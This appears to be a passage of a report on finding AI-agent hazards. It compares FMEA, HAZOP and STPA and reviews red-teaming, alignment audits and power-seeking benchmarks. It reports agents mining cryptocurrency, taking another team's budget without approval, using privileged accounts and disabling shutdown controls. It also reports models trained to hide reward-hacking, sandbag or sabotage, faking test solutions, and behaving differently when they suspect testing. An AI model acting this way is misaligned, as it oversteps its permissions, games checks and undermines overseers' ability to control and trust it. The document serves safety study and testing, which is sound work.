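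Network alarms go off only after the agent has acted. At UK AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. An alert may also point to the wrong cause, as the Alibaba team found. The team needed detailed records of when the agent had used each tool to identify it as the source.

An alarm also needs something unusual to detect. Mining traffic is easy to recognise, but an email to the finance department or a contract signed within the spending limit is not suspicious. The company could set alerts for the purchasing agent's computing use, new accounts and spending per supplier. But someone would have to decide how much of each is normal, and an agent that expands slowly could avoid triggering any alert.

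### What a reviewer could have predicted

Someone reading "solve this software task" might list broken code, deleted files, and solutions that pass the tests without working as risks. The Alibaba team anticipated most of these. Very probably no one would have added cryptocurrency mining, and studying the wording for longer would not have helped.

A reviewer might not have foreseen the mining even by asking what would help the agent succeed, as works for the warehouse, because mining does little for a software task. The same question would have been more useful for the hacking exercise, where a reviewer might well have thought of fake accounts, since human attackers use them to break into networks.

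For ROME, a more useful question is what the agent could reach. This table imagines part of an answer:

| Within reach | Why a software task might need it | What else it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A command line | To run and test code | Running any other program |
| Outgoing internet access | To download software | Sending data out, or giving outsiders a way in |
| Graphics processors | For a few machine-learning tasks | Mining, or other work that earns money |
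| The internal network | Usually no reason | Finding data, passwords or more machines |

A reviewer who can't fill in the last column can still use the middle one. If most tasks don't need graphics processors or the internal network, the team can block access to them without predicting what an agent would do with them. Blocking access would also protect against pointless habits and infected packages, so the reviewer doesn't have to know which explanation of the mining is right.

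The table looks easier to write in hindsight than it was, and asking the question once is not enough. UK AISI had considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. At Alibaba, the sandbox rules probably looked adequate on paper, and only testing the barrier could have shown that traffic was getting through.

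The last column also depends on who fills it in. An expert in training language models might not think of mining, but a cloud security engineer probably would, because intruders often use stolen computing power to mine. Alibaba Cloud's firewall could already recognise the traffic, so people at the company knew about the hazard before ROME existed, but they had prepared for it as something a human intruder would do.

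## Hazard analysis from engineering: FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

Like Alibaba, companies that build brakes, aircraft and chemical plants can't count on the person who knows about a hazard to mention it in a review. They therefore use methods with questions set in advance, and a team answers every question for every part of the design, including the parts nobody is worried about.

In three common methods, the team questions different aspects of a system. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers its parts, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) covers the flows through it, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers the commands that control it. For an AI agent, the choice of method strongly affects whether anyone notices that the agent could acquire resources.

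### How each part could fail

A team doing an FMEA works upwards from the parts:

1. Split the system into parts.
2. Write down what each part is for.
3. List the ways each part could fail, with the causes and effects.
4. Score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".
5. Decide what to do about the failures, usually starting with the highest numbers.

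*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a system that brakes a car automatically when it is about to hit something. A software fault could prevent one part from switching from automatic to manual braking, and the car might then crash. On scales from 1 to 5, the analyst scored this failure 5 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, which gives a risk priority number of 80 out of a possible 125.

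The warehouse agent's parts might be a forecast, an ordering tool, a payment tool and stock sensors. The forecast could be too low, an order could go out twice, a payment could bounce, or a sensor could count an empty box as a full one. These failures are worth knowing about. But if the agent ties every local supplier into an exclusive contract, no part has failed, because the forecast is accurate, the emails arrive and the payments clear.

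Analysts can define "failure" broadly enough to cover this. Sulaman and colleagues point out that software often behaves incorrectly rather than breaking as hardware does. Their FMEA includes an attacker posing as a sensor, and a braking system that keeps running when it should have stopped. A manager could similarly write "uses more computing than it needs" next to the forecast, but the worksheet has no prompt for this, so the manager would need to have the idea already.

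Even if the manager did write it down, it might get a low priority score. In the braking study, the attacker scored 5 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection. Multiplied together, these gave 15, the lowest of the 21 risk priority numbers. A team that has never seen an agent talk the finance department into a higher spending limit would probably score that 1 for likelihood too. With 4 for severity and 4 for detection, its risk priority number would be 16, lower than the 24 for spoiled food (2 × 4 × 3).

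Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that multiplying the scores is unsound because they are ranks, like finishing places in a race. A severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. On scales from 1 to 10, a severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives a product of 192, and so does a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

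### Guidewords for the warehouse

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP for plants full of pipes. The team works like this:

1. Divide the plant into sections, such as a length of pipe between two tanks.
2. State what should happen there, for example "20 litres of water a minute at 15 degrees".
3. Combine each guideword with each property of the flow, to get "no flow", "more flow", "reverse flow", "more temperature" and so on.
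4. For every combination that makes sense, work out what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are good enough.
5. Go on to the next section.

A warehouse goal has no pipes, so the manager has to decide what flows. Stock is the obvious choice because the goal mentions it. Money, computing time and access to systems also flow, but towards the agent, and the goal says nothing about them except that costs should be low. The guidewords give very different results for the two:

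| Guideword | Applied to stock | Applied to money, computing time and access |
|---|---|---|
| No | The shelves are empty | The agent loses its budget and stops ordering |
| More | Food spoils | It takes over another team's computing budget, or gets its spending limit raised |
| Less | The expensive lines run out | It can't afford a proper forecast and guesses |
| As well as | A delivery of flour brings in pests | It buys the supplier as well as the goods, or gets into the payroll system as well as the purchasing system |
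| Part of | Half an order arrives | A payment goes out without the second signature |
| Reverse | Goods go back to the supplier | A supplier gets into the company's systems |
| Other than | The shelves fill up with screws | It uses a colleague's account instead of its own |

The stock column is mostly the manager's original list, better organised. It contains no acquisitions, even under "more". In the other column, "more" and "as well as" produce acquisitions directly, and "other than" produces a borrowed account. The remaining four guidewords produce cases in which the agent has too little, a step is missing or somebody else gains.

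So the guideword "more" doesn't help much until the manager applies it to what the agent uses. A manager with time for only one column should fill in the right one, because people think of the entries in the left column anyway. Anyone who fills in the table after reading about ROME has the benefit of hindsight, which makes the hazards easier to spot than they would be for a manager who hasn't read about it.

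The second step of a HAZOP, writing down what is normal, may help as much as the guidewords. The team can't judge "more computing" until somebody has written down how much is normal. If the manager writes "about 40 hours a month", the team can compare the agent's use with that figure, and the security staff can use it to set an alarm.

HAZOP also fits an AI goal badly at that step. Engineers assume that the plant is safe when it runs as designed, and they look for departures from the design. An agent that acquires extra computing power is still following its goal, even though it has departed from what the manager expected and may never have put into words.

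Reviewing a process one section at a time can also hide hazards. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, recommends adding "global nodes" that cover the whole process, because some scenarios don't show up in any single section. Similarly, ten ordinary contracts, one for each product, could together give the agent control of a local market, and a team reviewing them one by one might approve them all.

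### Commands that go on too long

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA in the late 2000s. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools, most of them 50 to 70 years old, rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Leveson has an interest in promoting her own method, but STPA does suit the analysis of an agent that works exactly as designed, because it treats an accident as a loss of control, which need not involve a broken part.

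The analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands going one way and feedback coming back.
3. Ask four questions about each command. Could it do harm if nobody gives it? If it is given but is wrong or unsafe? If it comes too early, too late or out of order? If it stops too soon or continues too long?
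4. For each unsafe command, work out the conditions that could lead to it.

One of the warehouse agent's commands might be "reserve computing time". If the agent never gives it, there is no forecast and the shelves may run empty. If the agent gives it unsafely, it reserves machines another team needs. If the timing is wrong, the agent takes them just before that team's monthly deadline. If the command continues too long, the agent keeps the machines after the forecast is done, in case they are useful later.

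"Continued too long" is probably the best of the four prompts for finding expansion. Applied to a login, it immediately suggests the old password that the manager's list left out, and applied to a contract, it suggests a supplier tied up for ten years. "Unsafe" covers all of these in principle but is too broad to bring anything specific to mind. "Not given" leads back to empty shelves, much as "no" does in a HAZOP.

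Analysts don't always use the prompt, however. Sulaman and colleagues include "applied too long" in their description of STPA, but their published worksheet for the braking system has a column only for commands that stop too soon. That column applied to one of the 14 commands, a collision warning. Omitting "applied too long" may not matter much for brakes, but it would remove the most useful question to ask about a purchasing agent.

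In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the agent would keep the machines. If the goal doesn't count their cost, the designers can charge the agent for computing. If nobody tells the agent that another team is waiting, they can have a message sent to it when someone is. If the person who could take the machines back never sees who is using them, they can make every reservation expire overnight.

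This analysis depends on the diagram. A manager would naturally draw an arrow from the finance department to the agent, because finance sets the spending limit. Without an arrow from the agent back to finance, the diagram has no command called "ask finance for a higher limit", so nobody asks the four questions about it. Drawing an arrow from the agent to every person who can change its limits would help.

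### The same brakes, analysed twice

It is hard to tell from descriptions of the methods which one finds more hazards. Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same braking system. One researcher did the STPA first, and another then did the FMEA without having looked at the results.

FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. Thirteen were on both lists, making 30 different hazards in all. The two methods found similar kinds of hazard, although STPA gave more detailed causes. Neither identified a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in such a system.

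Earlier comparisons had favored STPA more. In one of them, by Cody Fleming, Leveson and others, STPA produced 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who ran those comparisons had invented STPA or helped develop it. They may have been better at using it, so a company new to the method shouldn't expect the same results.

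The independent comparison also has a weakness, because it had only one analyst for each method. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five years in research. It is therefore impossible to tell whether differences in their results came from the methods or the analysts.

The researchers also rated their confidence in each step. For STPA, they reported "almost a complete analysis result" for the hazards and their causes, although the FMEA had found eight hazards that the STPA had missed. So people using a structured method can still be overconfident, as they are with short lists of reasons a car won't start, and a long, tidy worksheet may even encourage this.

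### Estimating what both teams missed

When two lists disagree, the capture-recapture formula that biologists use to count animals gives an estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found 10 of the first team's 40, or a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of all the hazards there are, then its 30 must be a quarter of the total, which is therefore about 120:

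40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Together the teams have listed 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different hazards, which is half the estimated total of 120. If the lists had shared 25 hazards instead of 10, the estimated total would have been 48, and the teams would have found 45 of them.

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) describes an experiment that Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber published in 2009. Two teams from the same group of English hospitals carried out separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams didn't agree on the five most serious failures, and their risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other.

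Another experiment, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), compared two methods at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Five staff members used a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Five others with matching jobs used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a leader goes through the work step by step and asks questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"

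The formula gives these estimates for the three comparisons:

| What the teams analysed | Hazards on each list | On both lists | Estimated total | Share each team found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes (FMEA and STPA) | 21 and 22 | 13 | about 36 | 59% and 62% |
| Antibiotics (two FMEAs) | 50 and 50 | 17 | about 147 | 34% and 34% |
| Warfarin service (FMEA and SWIFT) | 72 and 61 | about 23 | about 190 | 38% and 32% |

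Potts and colleagues calculated the last total themselves, using a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. In both hospital studies, a team of professionals following a set procedure appears to have found only about a third of the hazards in their everyday work.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the antibiotic lists with real events. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents, and 13 of them (59 per cent) were of kinds that the FMEA teams had listed. This is close to the share expected from the formula, since the two lists together contain 83 different failures, or 56 per cent of the estimated 147. With so few incidents the match may be luck, and hospital staff report only a small fraction of what goes wrong.

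Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, where the patient didn't get the drug at all. Professionals overlooked this even though it is about the simplest kind of failure. The HAZOP guideword "no" or STPA's question about commands that nobody gives would have made it hard to miss, though nobody repeated the exercise with those prompts.

### Why the estimate can be wrong

The estimated total number of hazards depends heavily on when two hazards are treated as the same. At the warfarin service, one team listed special patient needs in general and the other listed transport needs. Potts and colleagues called this a partial match and counted it as half. Counting partial matches in full would give a total of about 150, and counting them as non-matches would give about 260.

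The two lists also have to be independent. If one team looks mainly for broken parts and the other mainly for bad commands, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If there were another 60 hazards that neither team could have thought of, the estimate in the first example would still be 120, but the real total would be 180.

The warfarin study shows where such blind spots can come from. Earlier investigations had found serious communication problems between the service and other parts of the health system, especially family doctors, but both teams largely missed them. The teams also didn't mention needle safety, although the clinic takes blood, or the possibility that a patient's own paper record might not match the electronic one.

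Both teams had worked from the same map of the service, which included only the steps the service directly controlled. Because the map left out the handovers between organisations, neither method was likely to lead a team to consider them. One team asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Even so, all five people in the SWIFT group and four of the five in the other group thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

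A map of the company's purchasing would have the same gap. It would probably run from the stock count to the order to the payment, and stop at the edge of the purchasing department. The computing budget belongs to another team, the spending limit to finance and the passwords to IT, so the map would leave out nearly everything the agent might acquire. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down issues that seem out of scope and to reconsider the boundary regularly. With an agent, the manager could draw the boundary around whatever the agent's permissions let it reach, regardless of department.

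HAZOPs can have gaps too. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, blames most missed scenarios on clients who wouldn't let it analyse startup, shutdown and maintenance, although 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen outside routine operation. The consultancy has an interest in blaming its clients, but it describes the same problem the warfarin map had. For the warehouse, the equivalent might be a suppliers' strike, when an agent has much more reason than usual to seek extra money and authority.

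### Ninety-six hours for eight words

These methods take a lot of staff time. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012), quoted by Westgard, estimates that a healthcare FMEA typically takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) tells beginners to plan for 10 to 15 hours of meetings even if the topic is narrow. During a six-month trial in a children's hospital, described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time.

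Few managers would spend 96 hours reviewing the goal "keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost", and a shorter exercise may provide most of the benefit. At the warfarin service, the SWIFT workshop took two hours and the FMEA took six, including lunch, and SWIFT identified more than twice as many risks per hour. But the FMEA group also scored its risks and decided which to pursue. SWIFT fully matched none of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious, and partly matched five.

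People who have used FMEA seem to know its limits. In interviews for *Failure mode and effects analysis*, a study of UK hospital staff, 20 pharmacists and a nurse described the method as structured but subjective. Many of the reported benefits come from talking with colleagues about how the work is really done, as they do in a good premortem.

Reviewers also have to work through long lists. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, three-quarters of which used FMEA. In one study that used both FMEA and STPA on the same kind of treatment, FMEA produced 132 possible failures, while STPA produced 83 unsafe commands and 472 scenarios that could lead to them. STPA has no step for ranking the results, so a manager may give little thought to a scenario far down the list, such as one about an old password.

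The length of a list is also a poor guide to its quality. Two studies in the review used FMEA on the checking of patients' charts, and one listed 594 possible failures while the other listed 50. Much of that difference may come from how finely each team divided the work. Ranking the failures would help, but risk priority numbers rank them badly, particularly when nobody has seen the hazard yet. For an agent, it might be better to start with whatever would be hardest to undo. The company can take back a computing budget in an afternoon, but undoing the agent's purchase of a supplier would take longer.

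Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues studied the use of FMEA and STPA in machine learning. The 30 practitioners they interviewed thought the methods could structure their reviews of social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. The researchers also applied both methods to text-to-image systems and found hazards in how models, users and development teams work together, which a review of the model alone could have missed. But money or passwords would do little to help an image generator with its task, so the study was a weak test of whether these methods reveal the dangers of expansion.

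How teams act on their findings may matter as much as how many they have. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that most of the recommended fixes gave staff more to do, such as new procedures (in 62 per cent of the studies), extra checks (54 per cent) and training (44 per cent). Very few studies proposed redesigning the work to remove the source of the problem. Hospitals often have no choice, because they can't rebuild a radiotherapy machine they buy from a supplier, but the company can usually change what its purchasing agent is allowed to do. If the agent can't sign a contract for longer than three months or log in to anything except the ordering system, several rows of the guideword table need no further checking.

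## Red teams and audits of trained models

An STPA diagram covers only the commands that somebody drew. A company can also run the purchasing agent in a copy of its warehouse and watch what it does. The agent may do things nobody imagined, so a test can reveal a hazard that no reviewer would have listed. But a test covers only the situations that the testers set up. If the copy has no finance department, the testers won't find out whether the agent would try to persuade finance to raise its spending limit.

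Both points apply to *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a benchmark that puts AI models in charge of a Linux computer and tests whether they try to gain power. The researchers also sent the models a security alert telling them to abandon their task, with a code that matched the one in their instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, usually because it thought an impostor had sent them. The researchers recorded this separately because it was not one of the five kinds of power-seeking they had set out to measure, and they would not have seen it without sending the alert.

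Red teams try to make a system misbehave. In an alignment audit, investigators search a trained model for goals or habits that its developers did not intend.

### The auditing game

An audit is hard to judge when nobody knows what there was to find. To avoid this problem, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of people to discover it, in the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

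The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models can have biases, such as preferring answers of a certain style whether or not they are better. Marks and colleagues trained their model on made-up documents describing 52 such biases, then trained it to exploit them and keep quiet about doing so. It might add chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it, for example, or end an answer by recommending films. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of the model. When a user asked the copy to explain something like photosynthesis, it did so and then suggested two documentaries about plants. An auditor could easily notice this habit, but it was hard to work out that dozens of unrelated habits all served one aim, a high score from the reward model.

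Three of the four teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes later experiments in which AI agents played the same game. The results suggest that success depended on a tool for searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal calculations.

Conversation alone was much less useful. Marks and colleagues had found two unusual ways of prompting the original model that revealed something about the biases, one in 1.2 per cent of samples and the other in 11.4 per cent. Both almost always failed on the copy. But Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern inside the copy that became active when the copy exploited a bias. They did not run a new game, so they don't know whether the pattern would have led a team to the answer.

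A company that rents a model for its purchasing agent can usually talk to the model but can't search its training data or examine its internals, so it would have to rely on the methods that did worst. Wider access may not be enough either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors with several kinds of access could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

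### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can repeat a game with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure how often the agents succeed and which tools help them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

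| Test | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | Four human teams | Three found the objective |
| Same game | One AI agent | 13% of attempts succeeded |
| Same game | Many AI agents, with their findings pooled | 42% |
| AuditBench | AI agent that could only chat | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Sabotage game | AI agent alone | Found one of three saboteurs |
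| Sabotage game | AI agent and a person | Classified all five models correctly |

The agents in the first game tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. Pooling helped, but less than one might expect. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, have a 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43 per cent chance of at least one success. So the pooled agents did about as well as four independent auditors would if someone could always recognise the right answer. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their results.

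On AuditBench, agents often had the evidence but didn't know what it meant. One hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests. An interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for faked solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis is hard.

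Giving the agents ready-made evidence could make them less successful. Agents that received summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Their success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent, although they did better on some behaviours. A list of suggested hazards could distract the warehouse manager in the same way.

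In the sabotage game, Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per audit. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall summary left out the evidence against two of the saboteurs. The human auditor found that evidence within two hours by reading the most suspicious conversations. But the auditor knew to look for sabotage, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it.

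*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, a small trained add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded on AuditBench 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best method tested. The researchers also tried the add-on on the copy of the model from the auditing game, which was known to have learned 52 behaviours. The model reported 16 of them, or 31 per cent, but never mentioned the objective behind the behaviours. The add-on also makes models report behaviours they don't have, so someone has to check every report.

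### People and automated attacks

Red-teamers usually know what they want a model to do and are looking for a way to make it happen. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for manual ones. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic search, but successful manual attempts were about five times faster on some challenges that required creative reasoning.

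Only 5.2 per cent of these people used automation, and they may already have been more skilled. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and that a program can make far more attempts for the same effort. So the gap of 22 percentage points doesn't show that a program would beat an expert.

Human and automated red teaming also find different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss effective inputs that look unnatural, while automated methods miss some strategies that people have discovered, which is a reason to use both. But in the security challenges, someone had already decided what counted as a success. A program that tries a million times to make the purchasing agent reveal a password will not detect that the agent has bought a supplier, because it checks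 only whether the password was revealed.

### What the testers were told

Instructions influence what testers look for. In a 2024 survey, Michael Feffer and colleagues argued that AI red-teaming generally lacked structure, and they offered a list of questions for people planning an exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a review of 228 exercises and methods. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

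The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Everything about the attacker stayed the same except its instructions.

Very broad and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Instructions that included examples of harm also did better, but those that defined the harm did worse. Advising the warehouse manager to "look for any misuse of resources" may therefore be less productive than saying "find anything bad" or "see whether it takes the forecasting team's computing budget", because it is narrower than the first and less specific than the second.

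However, the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they revealed. A tester who repeats one successful attack a hundred times can score very well while revealing few kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues do argue that instructions limit the harms an exercise can find, and none of their three kinds of harm involves a system acquiring money or access for itself.

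The testers' backgrounds may well matter too, but the simulations used the same attacker throughout, so they can't show how much.

### Taking another team's budget

Some tests measure resource acquisition directly. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven office tasks, one of which closely matches the hazard missing from the manager's list. In that task, an agent has to prevent a slowdown in a cloud service whose budget has run short. It can scale the service back and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in the other tasks include using an account with higher privileges and disabling the controls that are about to shut a machine down.

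Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The researchers also changed one condition at a time to see what made shortcuts more common:

| Change from the basic version | Effect on the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
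| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt says success is critical | 0.0 |

When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it at a rate 7.6 points lower if it was no longer useful. This is good evidence that agents took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts were useful. The figures also imply that 18 of the 86 shortcuts were permitted, so the rate of rule-breaking was lower than 5.1 per cent.

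The agents usually tried the official route first. In one run where that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits it lacked from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortage and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, blocking the official route led to shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the rules or an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18. A company testing its purchasing agent should therefore have the mock finance department refuse some requests, because an agent whose requests are always granted has no reason to take anything.

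Resource acquisition was rarer in *SysAdmin*, at an average rate of 0.87 per cent before human review. A judging model flagged power-seeking of any kind in 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Tasks that took the models 16 to 20 turns had about nine times as much flagged power-seeking as those that took five or fewer. Agents may seek more power when they are stuck, although some of the flagged behaviour was confusion. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a list of future tasks and started on them before anyone asked.

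The result also depends on what the researchers chose to count. They told their judges not to flag unnecessary use of administrator privileges if it was standard practice, but a reviewer worried about an agent that keeps old passwords might want such use flagged.

### Does the prompt invite the result?

An agent told to seek power will probably do so. Azarm and colleagues tested this by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and keep going when told to stop, and their judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can recognise obvious cases, but also that a prompt can easily produce the behaviour a test is supposed to discover.

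Critics question how prompts are framed in InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues. Its 76 tasks fall into six groups, including avoiding shutdown, hacking computer systems and making copies of itself. A judging model decides whether each answer expresses reasoning toward such behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues include the benchmark among tests that often use special framings to pressure the model. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) labelled the prompts and found that 41 of the 76 had a harmful framing and 44 presented people as an obstacle. A model's answer to such a prompt may only be a continuation of the story it was given.

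Researchers ran the benchmark on a small open model, OLMo-3, at 16 points in its training. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave power-seeking answers to 19 of the 76 tasks (25.0 per cent). The number rose to 35 early in reinforcement learning (46.1 per cent), then fell to 9 by the end (11.8 per cent). Framing explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and removing its effect statistically did not change the overall drop.

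This answers part of the objection, because the drop does not seem to be caused by the harmful wording. But the rates still come from prompts that people wrote to bring out this behaviour, and they measure what the model wrote rather than what it would do with a company card. The peak is also doubtful, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at that point.

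*Instrumental Choices* better answers the objection that tests hint at what an agent should do, because it tested the effect of stressing success separately from the effect of blocking the official route. Stressing success did not change the agents' behavior, but blocking the route changed it a lot. So a test can put realistic pressure on an agent without suggesting how to respond. The objection is much stronger against prompts that describe humans as obstacles than against a scenario in which a finance department refuses a request.

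### What a clean result leaves open

Choosing test scenarios still requires people to imagine what a model might do, even though testing seems to make that unnecessary. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. The shortcut rate was about 10 per cent in those three and 1.4 per cent in the other four. Researchers who had thought of only those four would have reached a much more reassuring conclusion about the same models. The test's designers could include the other team's budget because they had already thought of an agent taking it.

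Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If an agent takes another team's budget in 1 per cent of runs, 100 independent runs have a 63 per cent chance of showing it at least once, and about 300 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but a model that takes them 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result. For an agent that handles 200 orders a day, even a 1 per cent rate could mean two incidents a day.

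A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Newer Anthropic models suspected this more often in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they could not count suspicions that a model never wrote down. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a January 2026 version of Petri with 70 new scenarios and better measures to make tests realistic.

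Using real materials can also make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code for building its tests. Their measure of how well the tests passed for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. A company has an advantage because it can build its test warehouse from its own past orders and emails.

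Planted objectives may make audits look more effective than they are. On AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the type of model that was easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training to plant a behaviour may leave clearer traces inside a model than a behaviour that develops more gradually. But some planted behaviours may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour.

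Searching a model's training data may not reveal instrumental hazards. It helped auditors in the 2025 game because the researchers had put documents about the biases there. A purchasing agent could work out for itself that owning a supplier would lower its costs, even if its training data contained no instructions to buy one.
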